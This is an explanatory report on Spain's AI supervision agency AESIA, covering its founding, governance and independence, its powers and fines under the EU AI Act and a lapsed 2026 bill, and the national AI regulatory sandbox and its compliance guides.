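# AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising artificial intelligence

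## How the agency was founded and who runs it

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is the Spanish state agency for supervising artificial intelligence. It is based in A Coruña, in north-west Spain, and answers to the government through the digital ministry. Its task, according to its official description, *Información Institucional*, is to ensure the safe and ethical use of AI in Spain. That covers inspections and penalties under EU law, as well as advice and training for companies, public bodies and citizens. The government calls it the first AI supervision agency in any European country, most recently in La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), the slides presenting its AI governance bill. The claim is plausible, since ministers approved the agency's statute in August 2023, almost a year before the EU law it was meant to enforce came into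 force.

### The law behind the agency

That law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which grades uses of AI by the harm they could do. Article 5 bans certain "prohibited practices", such as social scoring and some kinds of harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Systems are high-risk either because they are part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine, a toy or a medical device (Annex I), or because they serve a sensitive purpose such as hiring, education or border control (Annex III). Lighter transparency duties are meant to ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot and that deepfakes are labelled. Most other systems face few duties or none.

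Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties. The European Commission directly supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, under separate rules.

The Act applies in stages:

- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force, with almost no duties yet.
- 2 February 2025: the bans on prohibited practices apply.
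- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models begin, and member states must have named their authorities.
- 2 August 2026: the Act applies in general, including most transparency duties.
- 2 December 2027: the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III apply.
- 2 August 2028: the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I apply.

The last two dates, originally August 2026 and August 2027, were changed by the Digital Omnibus, the EU package that amended the Act. On the eve of general application, de la Serna (2026) pointed out in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that the result was lopsided, because new transparency duties began on time while protection against AI tools used in employment or migration had to wait. The largest part of a national supervisor's future caseload therefore does not exist yet.

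Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to name at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves and oversees the organisations that certify high-risk systems. A market surveillance authority inspects AI systems on the market or in use, orders corrections and imposes fines. Each country also needs a single point of contact, through which the Commission, other member states and the public can deal with its AI authorities. Spain had set up an agency some time before the August 2025 deadline, but the government did not send Congress the bill that names the country's authorities and sets penalties until 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026).

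### From a budget line to a building

In the state budget law for 2022, dated 28 December 2021, parliament authorised the government to promote the creation of a state agency for AI supervision, which became AESIA. The budget set aside 5 million euros for the launch, the news site ESMARTCITY reported. The project was also part of Spain's recovery plan, the programme of reforms and investments financed by the EU after the pandemic.

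The government next chose where AESIA would be based. It wanted the seat fixed before the agency existed, so that a cluster of specialists could form around it. In March 2022 it had approved a procedure for towns to compete to host new state bodies, as part of a policy of spreading the public sector around the country. Candidates needed strong AI research and business, and could improve their bids by offering a building, money towards the move or help for relocated staff. A consultative commission under the territorial policy ministry assessed the bids. There were 16, according to ESMARTCITY (2022), and the commission unanimously backed A Coruña, which had offered La Terraza, a building in the Méndez Núñez gardens. The Council of Ministers confirmed the choice on 5 December 2022.

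Sixteen days later, the start-ups law (Law 28/2022, of 21 December) gave the agency a firm legal basis by authorising its creation. Ministers then put the statute through an urgent procedure and approved it on 22 August 2023. The state gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), published it as BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023). In the preamble, the government openly said it was acting ahead of the EU. It based the agency on the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, which would have required every member state to choose one "national supervisory authority". In the final Act, EU legislators divided that role between notifying and market surveillance authorities, of which a country may have several. In its AI governance bill, the Spanish government shares supervision among AESIA and other bodies.

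Under the decree, the Governing Council had to meet within three months and appoint a director at its first session. The secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI, the part of the digital ministry responsible for the agency, announced the council's members in December 2023, roughly on schedule. ESMARTCITY listed Carme Artigas, then secretary of state, as chair, along with six officials. The seat for an outside expert went to Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher who directs the ELLIS Alicante foundation. The director arrived later than planned, on 12 June 2024.

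A week after that, on 19 June, the minister José Luis Escrivá presented the agency and its logo to the public. The government's account of the event, La Moncloa's *Escrivá* (2024), lists five missions for AESIA. Two are to supervise under the AI Act and to coordinate its application with the Commission's AI Office and other countries' supervisors. The other three are to act as a "think & do tank", promote AI innovation and take part in the global debate on AI. These missions are broad, and the agency will also have to impose fines.

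Escrivá's ministry expected La Terraza to be ready that summer, but it was not. Staff worked from home until February 2025, when they moved temporarily into the first floor of another building in the city, the Casa de Veeduría, during the renovation. The Governing Council met there in person on 14 February, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña* (2025). Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) reports that the agency had its seat in La Terraza by September 2026.

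### Who decides what

AESIA has its own legal personality and assets, and autonomy in its management. Under Spanish administrative law it is also "attached" to the digital ministry, and its statute ties the two closely.

The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI is automatically the agency's president, so the presidency changes whenever the government replaces the secretary of state. Between December 2023 and February 2025 the post passed from Artigas to Mayte Ledo and then to María González Veracruz. The president represents the agency, calls and chairs Governing Council meetings, breaks tied votes, signs agreements with other bodies and proposes candidates for director. Article 13 also lets the president issue any resolutions and guidelines the agency's work requires.

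The Governing Council (Consejo Rector), the agency's top collective body, monitors its work and approves the draft budget, the annual accounts, the yearly activity report and the list of posts. The director drafts the multi-year management contract, which sets the agency's objectives and resources. The council then proposes the contract, and the digital and finance ministries approve it. The council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal. It must meet at least once every six months.

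The governing body has nine members: the president, the director, four officials from the digital ministry, one from the finance ministry, one from the industry ministry, and an outside expert nominated jointly by two advisory bodies on AI and digitalisation. The digital minister appoints every member except the president. Decisions need a simple majority, and the president and the four digital ministry officials hold five of the nine votes. The digital ministry can therefore pass any decision, including one to replace the director, without support from the other members.

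The director runs the agency from day to day, heading the staff, signing contracts, spending the budget, and exercising any agency power that the statute does not give to another organ. The director has the rank of a director-general in the state administration, may hold no other job, and must have relevant qualifications and experience, particularly in AI. The director reports to the president and must manage the agency in line with guidelines from the ministry.

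The statute does not set a fixed term for the director. *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación*, the agency's initial plan of August 2024, included a five-year term and a larger Governing Council that would have added the health, transport, economy, justice and interior ministries. Neither change took effect, because a plan cannot amend a royal decree. When the council met in A Coruña in February 2025, it still had six ministry representatives, as the statute prescribes.

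### Two directors in eighteen months

The first director was Ignasi Belda, listed as Ignacio Belda Reig in the official notice, BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024). He won an open competition that drew 106 candidates from business, universities and elsewhere. Applications opened on 8 April 2024 and closed a month later. A committee of experts assessed a selection of the candidates on AI experience, management skills, legal knowledge, ethical perspective and contacts, then advised the president, who proposed Belda to the council.

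Belda came from outside the ministry. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024) describes him as a computer engineer with doctorates in AI and technology law who had run the Barcelona Science Park, a public research institution. In 2019 he founded MiWEndo Solutions, which developed a device to help detect polyps that can lead to colorectal cancer. On paper, his background closely matches the needs of a regulator that has to read both source code and regulations.

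On 19 December 2025, a year and a half later, the Governing Council replaced Belda with Alberto Gago Fernández, on the proposal of González Veracruz. After studying translation, European law, data protection and international relations, Gago worked at the European Commission for eight years, first on health policy and then on EU data legislation, including the Open Data Directive. Gago then spent four years as an adviser to Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation, and in that time helped to design the country's AI sandbox, a scheme for testing AI systems under official guidance, worked on setting up AESIA, and took part in the AI Act negotiations during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. Gago's last post before AESIA was head of the ministry's office for the Spain Digital 2030 programme and international affairs. In September 2026, Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026)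 reported on an interview with Gago, who was still director.

The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025) gives the reason for the change as a "new stage" in which the government wanted to strengthen the agency as a tool for giving citizens security and confidence in the use of AI. It credits Belda with launching the agency and does not criticize the work. The ministry did not say whether Belda had resigned, and it mentioned no competition like the one held in 2024. Gago clearly knew the AI Act and the agency well, but the secretary of state, who chairs the agency, had chosen an official from the ministry to run it.

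### How independent is it?

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It lets each country choose the legal form, so attaching a supervisor to a ministry does not in itself break the Act. Independence depends on how far a minister could influence a case, and the Spanish statute allows a good deal of influence. The ministry chairs the agency, holds a majority on its council, sets guidelines for its director and can replace the director without giving a reason.

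The same ministry is also responsible for promoting AI. In its slides presenting the bill, La Moncloa advertised more than 1.5 billion euros for rolling out the technology. If AESIA had to open a case against a company or public body over an AI project funded with that money, the agency's president could be the official who had backed the project.

Some parts of the statute limit the minister's influence. Article 8 commits the agency to "technical independence", based on the competence and professional responsibility of its staff. Decisions by the president, the council or the director are also final within the administration, so a company that loses a case can challenge the decision in court but cannot ask the minister to overturn it. This protects decisions the agency has already made, but does much less to protect the earlier choice of whether to open an investigation. The rules would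 make it easy for a minister to interfere, though they are not evidence that one ever has.

In an annex to the initial plan, AESIA compared the state agency with a public business entity, a state-owned company and a special regime for managing recovery money. The government chose the state agency for its speed and flexibility in hiring, contracting and budgeting, and for its capacity to handle large sums from the recovery plan within EU deadlines. These are sensible reasons for a body that runs programmes, but the comparison left out the independent administrative authority, the form that Spanish law provides for supervisors that need distance from the government. Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), already has that form.

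The AEPD was among the critics of the government's draft AI governance bill. Officials had estimated the budgetary cost of the new supervision at zero, partly because other authorities could sign agreements with AESIA for technical work. In its legal report, the AEPD (2026) objected that an independent authority should not have to depend on such help, and that the zero estimate breached Article 70's requirement of adequate money, staff and expertise. It estimated that its own AI department would cost 3 million euros, plus 450,000 for tasks that a later draft had added. Jove Villares (2025), a legal scholar, was concerned that under an earlier version the authorities' remits were likely to overlap in several areas, which would then need coordination.

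In reply, the government defends having several supervisors on grounds of expertise. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) stressed that products such as machinery, toys and vehicles would stay under the authorities that already oversee them. The government made only a small concession on AESIA's help to other authorities. The bill that reached Congress in June 2026 still allows this help, but adds the condition that it must never compromise the other authority's independence.

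The government went further on AESIA's own status. The draft that the AEPD reviewed contained no plan to change the agency's legal form, but the bill's second additional provision does. The future rules would have to guarantee AESIA's full organisational and functional independence. No public or private body could give it instructions when it inspects or imposes penalties. Its senior managers would have a transparent appointment procedure, a set term and a closed list of grounds for dismissal, and the agency would have sufficient money, technology and staff. The government briefly justifies the change as a way to ensure that AESIA can properly carry out its functions under the bill and the AI Act. Nearly all of these guarantees address weaknesses in the 2023 statute. For example, "a new stage" would be unlikely to justify removing a director under a closed list of grounds.

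The bill does not specify what kind of body AESIA would become. It refers only to Article 84 of Law 40/2015, the general law on the Spanish public sector, which lists autonomous bodies, public business entities, state agencies, independent administrative authorities, state companies and other types of body. AESIA is already a state agency, one of the listed types. The bill would give the new AESIA its own legal personality, assets, management autonomy and administrative powers, in almost the same words that the 2022 budget law used for a state agency. Read literally, the provision would allow the government to keep AESIA's present form and write better guarantees into its statute.

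The independent administrative authority is nonetheless the best fit. The listed guarantees are the ones that usually distinguish such a body, and adapting AESIA to one of the forms in Article 84 would make little sense if it kept its current form. The end of the bill also supports this reading. The government wants AESIA to supervise AI systems meant to influence elections, but the bill postpones that one power until the agency's new legal regime takes effect. The rest of the law would apply from the day after publication. For high-risk AI in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections, the AI Act sets a stricter standard of independence than the one in Article 70. The most likely explanation for the delay is that the government doubts whether AESIA would meet that standard in its present form.

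The preamble to the Congreso de los Diputados text describes six months as the maximum period for adapting the agency. The binding provision, however, gives the government six months from the law's entry into force to promote the necessary legislation, and sets no deadline for finishing it. If the government opts for an independent authority, Congress would have to vote again, because Law 40/2015 requires an act of parliament. AESIA's other new powers, including the power to fine, would not depend on that vote. For a time, perhaps a long one, the agency could be imposing penalties while still governed by its 2023 statute, with a secretary of state as its president.

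## What the agency may supervise and punish

It is doubtful whether AESIA can fine anyone yet. In the preamble to its AI governance bill, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, the government argues that Spain needs the bill partly because only a law can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. But the government also told parliament that the agency would have full sanctioning powers from 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's rules on penalties began to apply. The press has repeated this claim. As late as September 2026, El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) gave August 2025 as the starting date and 35 million euros as the maximum fine.

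### What AESIA can do without a new law

AESIA arguably already has the power to punish violations of the AI Act. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in Spain without any national law. Its bans already bind companies, so a company that runs a banned social scoring system in Spain today is breaking the law. Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines, and AESIA's official tasks include imposing penalties.

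Article 99 requires member states to write the rules on penalties themselves. An August 2026 dossier on the bill, by documentation staff at the Congreso de los Diputados, lists what the Act leaves to each country: naming the authorities, setting the penalty procedure, regulating inspections and making sure that someone can use the power to punish. Spain has no law that does this. The laws that authorised AESIA's creation did not list any AI infringements, and its statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. Law 40/2015 also requires a law to confer the power to punish expressly. A company that AESIA fined today would have a strong case against the fine in court.

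AESIA can still advise companies, publish guidance and examine systems whose owners cooperate. It is unclear whether it can compel inspections. Its statute gives it supervisory tasks, but the bill was meant to designate it as a market surveillance authority and make obstructing an inspection punishable. For now, a company that refuses to cooperate faces little risk of punishment by AESIA. A later law would only partly fix this, because Spain's constitution rules out punishing conduct that was not an infringement at the time. Companies that stop a banned practice before the law takes effect will probably never be fined under it.

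### The bill lapsed in October 2026

Ministers approved the bill on 26 May 2026. On 8 June the governing board of Congress sent it to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments. The bill was still in committee in August. On 5 October, BOE's *Real Decreto 806/2026, de 5 de octubre* (2026) dissolved both chambers and called elections for 29 November.

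Pending bills, including the AI governance bill, lapse when parliament is dissolved. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals in progress, and explained that parliament will debate them again only if someone reintroduces them. The new parliament does not meet until 23 December, according to Europa Press' *El BOE publica el RD de disolución de las Cortes* (2026), so Spain will almost certainly enter 2027 without a law on AI penalties.

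Other countries were late too, though some have overtaken Spain. Germany passed a law on 28 July 2026 that names its authorities and sets penalties. Ireland designated its authorities by regulation in July 2025 and introduced a bill with penalties in June 2026. In August 2026, France and Italy were still working on their main implementing rules.

Spain's next government could reintroduce the lapsed bill unchanged, amend it or draft a new one. The bill is still the best available guide to the powers AESIA may eventually have.

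### Who would supervise what

The government chose to divide market surveillance among many bodies. AESIA would be the general supervisor. The data protection authority (AEPD) and the judiciary's governing council (CGPJ) would supervise the areas closest to policing, borders and the courts, and financial and product regulators would keep their own sectors. The letters in the table refer to the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act.

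| Authority | Prohibited practices | Other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation (a), exploiting vulnerable people (b), social scoring (c), inferring emotions at work or in education (f) | Critical infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services and benefits, most emotion recognition, radio equipment, transparency duties |
| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases (e), using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion (g) | Migration, asylum and border control, most biometric identification and categorisation |
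| CGPJ | Predicting crimes from profiling alone (d), most police use of live biometric identification in public places (h) | Law enforcement, the courts, and biometrics used in either |
| Bank of Spain | None | Credit scoring by the institutions it supervises |
| CNMV, the securities regulator | None | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Insurance directorate | None | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
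| Product authorities | None | AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices |

The AEPD and the CGPJ have their roles because the AI Act sets a stricter independence standard for these areas. The CGPJ already has a role in data protection in the courts, but police software would be a new field for it. These bodies would also have to certify some of the systems they supervise, because the market surveillance authority does the certification when police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use a high-risk system that needs outside certification.

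AESIA would also supervise whatever falls outside the other authorities' remits, such as credit scoring by a lender that neither the Bank of Spain nor the CNMV supervises. It would also supervise any practice that the EU bans in future, until ministers name another authority. But the bill's list of infringements covers only practices (a) to (h), so there would be no fine for a newly banned practice until parliament changed the law.

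Another clause could give AESIA much more work. If a product authority reports that it lacks the staff, money or technology to supervise AI, AESIA must take over until that authority is ready. A toy or lift inspectorate may well prefer this to hiring its own AI specialists.

The Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence, not AESIA, would approve the organisations that certify Annex III high-risk systems, with help from Spain's national accreditation body. The existing notifying authorities would keep this role for regulated products. The directorate belongs to the secretariat of state whose head is also AESIA's president.

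The European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The bill's article on scope mentions providers of these models, but the preamble excludes infringements that only the Commission may supervise, and none of the infringements listed in the bill concerns the models themselves. If a Spanish company builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model, AESIA would check whether users are told that they are talking to a machine, while the Commission would supervise the underlying model.

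### Contact point and "referee"

As Spain's single point of contact, AESIA would publish the authorities' contact details and coordinate their reports to the Commission. The authorities would report every year on prohibited practices and fines, and every two years on whether they have enough money and staff. AESIA would also publish every authority's penalties within 15 working days of hearing about them.

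AESIA would have less power over the sector authorities than a referee, although La Moncloa's slides on the bill call it the "árbitro", or referee, among them. It would chair a joint commission of market surveillance authorities, but the commission's decisions would not bind the CGPJ or any independent administrative authority, including the AEPD. With the rest, it would have to seek consensus. Before making a decision that could affect another authority's interests or powers, an authority would have to ask the other for a report, and the other would have ten working days to reply. No clause lets AESIA settle a disagreement about which authority should take a case.

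### From a complaint to a decision

Under the bill, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act could complain through a single window run by AESIA. The agency would have ten working days to forward the complaint to the right authority. If a job applicant suspected that an employer's AI tool had unlawfully rejected their application, AESIA would handle the complaint itself, because hiring is one of its fields. An employee of the company that made the tool could also report the suspected breach, with the protection that Spanish law gives to whistleblowers.

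AESIA could then ask for more information, inspect the system, order the company to correct it, or close the case and give its reasons. Before opening formal proceedings, it could hold a preliminary inquiry to establish the facts and find out who was responsible. If there was no other way to identify them, it could ask the tax and social security authorities for data. Inspectors would have the status of public authorities. AESIA could also send the system to a specialised laboratory for testing, and the provider would pay for the tests if they revealed a breach.

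If waiting would be dangerous, the agency could impose provisional measures, such as stopping sales, switching a system off or placing a warning to users inside the system. Measures taken before formal proceedings could last three months at most. For critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply, AESIA would first have to consult the national centre that protects it.

Only the authority can open penalty proceedings, even when a complaint prompted them. It would have 18 months to decide a serious or very serious case and nine months to decide a minor one. If it missed the deadline, the case would lapse, but the authority could start again within the limitation period of one year for minor infringements, three for serious ones and five for very serious ones. The company could challenge the final decision.

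The applicant, who may have lost a job to a faulty system, would have a much smaller role. Filing a complaint would not make anyone a party to the proceedings, so it would not in itself bring the right to see the file, argue the case or appeal. The government treats complaints as a way to detect problems, which keeps cases simpler but would leave the applicant with little control over what happens next.

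Public bodies would face the same investigation but no fines. The authority would declare the infringement, issue a warning and order corrections, and the officials involved could face disciplinary action. The AI Act lets each country exempt its public bodies from fines, but these bodies are the main users of AI in border control, policing, the courts and welfare benefits, where mistakes can do the most harm. A private company that sold them a faulty system could still be fined.

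The bill partly compensates by making the state's use of AI more open. Each state body would have to appoint an AI officer, and the government would compile an inventory of the AI systems used in electronic administrative procedures. There are wide exceptions, including for defence, cybersecurity and many fraud-detection systems.

### How high the fines could go

The bill sorts infringements into three classes:

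- **Very serious:** prohibited practices, and failure to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system.
- **Serious:** most other breaches, including selling a high-risk system that does not meet the requirements, neglecting human oversight, failing to label deepfakes, obstructing an inspection and giving the authorities misleading information.
- **Minor:** mostly paperwork, such as incomplete answers to the authorities or missing contact details.

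The minor class includes failure to seek authorisation before using biometric identification to search recorded material for a suspect, though this failure does not look minor. The usual offender would be a police force, which would receive a warning in any case.

Each class has two ceilings, one in euros and one as a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. The higher ceiling applies to most companies, but under Article 99 of the AI Act the lower one applies to small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups. The two right-hand columns show the resulting ceiling for a large company with a turnover of 1 billion euros and for a company with 20 million that meets the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

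| Infringement | Ceiling in the bill | Large company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €70 million | €1.4 million |
| Unreported serious incident | €15 million or 3% | €30 million | €600,000 |
| Serious | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million | €200,000 |
| Minor | €500,000 or 0.5% | €5 million | €100,000 |

For a prohibited practice, 7% of 1 billion euros is 70 million, twice the fixed amount. For the smaller company, 7% is 1.4 million. Without the special rule, it could be fined 35 million, well over a year's turnover. Under the bill, authorities "may" use the lower figure, but the AI Act requires them to, and EU law would prevail.

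These are maximums. The authority would have to weigh the harm, the number of people affected, intent, cooperation and the company's size. A company that admitted responsibility would get a 25% reduction, and one that paid before the decision would get another 25%, provided it gave up any administrative appeal. Together, these reductions would cut the large company's 70 million to 35 million. A company that ignored an order to fix the problem could face repeated extra fines, each up to 10% of the original. For a prohibited practice or a serious incident, the authority could also have the system withdrawn or disconnected.

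The bill's maximum fines match the AI Act's for prohibited practices but are lower for many other breaches, although the government presents them as matching. Article 99 of the Act sets a maximum of 15 million euros or 3% of turnover for breaches of most duties on high-risk systems and transparency. The bill classes the majority of these breaches as serious, with a maximum of 7.5 million or 1%, which the Act uses for incorrect or misleading information. If the next government keeps this classification, the Commission could reasonably object that Spain has cut the maximum penalty for the breaches AESIA is likely to see most often.

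### Where data protection law overlaps

AI systems that judge or watch people nearly always process personal data, so the AEPD can often act whether or not Spain has an AI law. In September 2026 it warned about a tool that screens CVs, and in October it issued warnings about video surveillance.

The CV tool could come under more than one authority. Under the bill, AESIA would check whether the provider had tested it properly and whether the employer had put a competent person in charge of it. Those requirements do not apply until December 2027. The AEPD supervises the use of applicants' data, and the rules it enforces already apply. The Labour Inspectorate would also keep its powers, and Spanish law already entitles workers' representatives to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect hiring and working conditions.

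Video surveillance is harder to assign, because the supervisor would depend on what the software does with the images. If a shop's cameras identified people by their faces, the AEPD would be responsible under both laws. If an employer used cameras to read its workers' emotions, the AI Act case would go to AESIA. The CGPJ would generally supervise police use. A camera system with several functions could fall under all three, and a software update could change which of them is responsible.

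A company might also receive two fines for the same conduct. The bill forbids punishing the same offender twice for the same facts on the same legal ground, but the government describes AI Act infringements as market offences, separate from breaches of other laws. One CV tool could therefore break both the AI Act and another law. The second authority would have to take the first fine into account when setting its own.

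The bill partly met the AEPD's objection to relying on AESIA for help, but it has no article on funding and so did little about the AEPD's complaint over money. After Congress published the text, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried the top data protection authority, and quoted a call for society to be "vigilant".

With the bill gone, the AEPD has neither the new tasks nor the money for them. It still has its powers under data protection law, including fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, and it must tell people who complain the outcome of their case. For now, the rejected job applicant would do better to complain to the AEPD.

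## The regulatory sandbox and the compliance guides

Spain also wanted to try out the AI Act on real systems before anyone had to comply with it. On 8 November 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating the Act, the government set up a regulatory sandbox by decree. BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023) came into force two days later because, the government said, the sandbox needed to start quickly. But the digital ministry did not open applications until December 2024.

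There was no final law to test yet, so the decree relied on the negotiating position the EU Council had adopted in late 2022. Because of the delay, the Act had been in force for almost five months by the time companies could apply, so they could prepare for the final text.

### The ministry ran it

The decree put the secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI in charge of the sandbox and gave AESIA no role. One of the secretariat's sub-directorates was to assess the applications. The ministry's Spain Digital 2030 office, which Alberto Gago headed before moving to AESIA, was to support the participants. When the government issued the decree, AESIA had been legally created but was not yet operating.

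AESIA became involved towards the end of the sandbox. It published the resulting guides and presented the plans for the next phase at the closing event in June 2026. It is understandable to think that AESIA ran the sandbox, since the secretary of state who ran it is also the agency's president.

### Who got in

Any company or public body that developed an AI system under its own name could apply to the sandbox if it was based in Spain, had a permanent establishment there or belonged to a group led by a Spanish member. A deployer could join only with the system's provider. The system had to be almost ready for the market, or already on sale and undergoing substantial changes. The decree excluded military systems and most of the uses that the EU was planning to ban, such as social scoring. It allowed general-purpose systems and foundation models, but the ministry limited its only call for applications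 to high-risk systems.

The selection criteria included innovation, social or business impact, how well the provider could explain the algorithm, and the quality of the technical report. The ministry also wanted a mix of sectors and company sizes, and small firms and start-ups earned extra credit.

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024) announced that the call would run from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It closed the call on 30 January instead, with 44 applications. On 3 April it provisionally selected 12 systems, which it described in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

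| Field | Selected systems |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions (Dedomena); transcription of emergency calls in Galicia (a Galician research centre) |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines (Veridas); facial recognition in crowds (Herta Security) |
| Employment | Ranking of job applicants on InfoJobs (Adevinta); matching of freelancers with projects (Shakers) |
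| Critical infrastructure | Monitoring of transport sites (Imotion Analytics); cybersecurity for electricity distribution (Loradix) |
| Machinery | Assistant that answers operators' questions about work instructions (Airbus) |
| Medical devices | Sleep treatment at home (Bit&Brain); automated phone calls to monitor patients (Tucuvi) |
| In vitro diagnostics | Risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes (Made of Genes) |

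This is a good spread for 12 places, but the ministry chose no systems for education, border control or the courts. In the last two areas, a public body's mistake can deprive someone of their freedom.

The number of companies is less clear. In April 2025 the ministry expected up to 18 small and medium-sized enterprises and 6 start-ups to take part, but in June 2026 it gave the same figures for the applicants. The later description fits better with the sandbox's 12 places.

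### What participants had to do

Each participant first agreed a plan with the ministry for meeting eight requirements, which closely follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems:

- a risk management system
- good-quality data for training and testing
- technical documentation
- automatic logs of what the system does
- enough transparency for users to interpret the results
- clear instructions for use
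- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The programme had three phases: training and advice on the law, adaptation of the system, and verification. The decree provided for draft guides, individual advice, a mailbox for questions and monthly meetings with the other participants. Unpaid outside experts were to help the companies and suggest improvements to the guides.

One of the participants was InfoJobs, a job site whose tool ranks applicants by comparing their CVs with a vacancy's requirements. The information its owner, Adevinta, gave the ministry is confidential, but the rules set out the steps it had to follow.

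In the first phase, Adevinta would have established that the tool is high-risk because it helps select people for jobs, and that Adevinta is the provider while the employers who use the tool are deployers. It would then have looked for ways the ranking could harm applicants, for example by marking down people with career breaks, and checked its data for the same problem. Recruiters would have needed instructions explaining what a compatibility score measures, and a practical way to question or ignore it. Adevinta also had to report on how the changes affected the gender gap.

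In the last phase, the company had to assess its own compliance and submit the evidence, including its quality management system and a plan for monitoring the tool in use. If the ministry was satisfied with the documents, it would call the company in to present and defend its assessment. Otherwise, the company had three months to correct the problems or leave the sandbox. The ministry could demand specific tests, but the procedure relied mostly on paperwork.

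Companies that finished the sandbox were entitled to proof of participation and a report on their results. Neither counts as certification, because the self-assessment had no legal effect outside the sandbox.

### No immunity and no money

The sandbox did not exempt participants from the rules, even temporarily. They still had to obey data protection law, and a new medical device still needed its usual certification before going on sale. If a system harmed someone, the company was liable for damage caused by a breach of the rules, negligence or intent.

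Participants received no protection from fines. This hardly mattered under the AI Act, because its high-risk requirements did not yet apply. But other laws did apply, and participants had to report any serious incident that might have breached them. If the system came under sector rules, the ministry would pass the report to the responsible authority. A company that reported a fault could therefore have been investigated.

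The decree also ruled out any payment to participants, in money or in kind. Sifted's *Spain fires the starting gun for its AI sandbox* (2023) reported that a technology lobby group had asked for financial help for start-ups and that the government had refused. By then 52 organisations had expressed interest. A year later there were 44 applications, so the refusal seems not to have put many off, although the applicants may have been different organisations. The main demand on participants was staff time, which is much harder for a start-up to spare than for Airbus.

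### Sixteen guides

The government's main aim for the sandbox was to produce guides that other companies could use. It planned to give participants draft guides, collect their comments as they applied the drafts, and publish the revised versions. In a description reposted in Civile.it's *Spain* (2025), AESIA credits the guides to the participants, technical assistants, the sandbox's experts and the authorities likely to supervise AI in Spain.

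The digital minister, Óscar López, announced the guides on 11 December 2025, when they were already on AESIA's website, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital. Five days later AESIA (2025) confirmed that there were 16.

The law firm ECIJA sorts AESIA's guides into introductory, technical and self-assessment groups in *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025). The first two guides, *Guía introductoria al Reglamento de IA* (2025) and *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025), introduce the EU AI Act and illustrate it with examples. The technical guides cover subjects such as risk management, quality and data governance. The last guide, *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* (2025), is a manual for the checklist that accompanies the guides.

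Risk management is a good example of what companies have to do. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to manage risks throughout a system's life. For software that phones patients at home, like Tucuvi's, the work could look like this:

1. **Identify the risks**, including those from foreseeable misuse. The software might mishear a symptom, or a patient might wait for the next call instead of ringing for an ambulance.
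2. **Estimate** how likely and how serious each one is.
3. **Reduce them**, by design where possible. The software could pass every unclear answer to a nurse. Warnings and staff training deal with what is left.
4. **Test the system** against measures chosen in advance, such as the share of serious symptoms it misses among older patients.
5. **Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable**, and record why.
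6. **Repeat the process** as information comes in from real calls.

The guides are not binding. AESIA presents them as practical recommendations for use until harmonised standards, the official EU technical standards, are ready. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows those standards, but a company that follows the guides gets no such presumption. AESIA would still find it awkward to punish a company for taking its advice, but the other supervisors would be freer to disagree.

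The first versions of the guides, dated 10 December 2025, are also out of date in places. AESIA promised to revise them once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements and created a new legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

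### Was it worth it?

The government held the closing event on 12 June 2026. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital reported in *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) that 11 systems had completed the programme, at a cost of about 4.3 million euros from the EU-financed recovery plan. It did not name the 11, so it is unclear whether the twelfth withdrew, failed or never started.

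That is about 390,000 euros per system, which would be expensive if the sandbox had helped only 11 providers. The guides make the cost easier to justify because any company can use them for free. Their value depends on how many companies use them and whether they help those companies avoid mistakes, and it is too early to know either.

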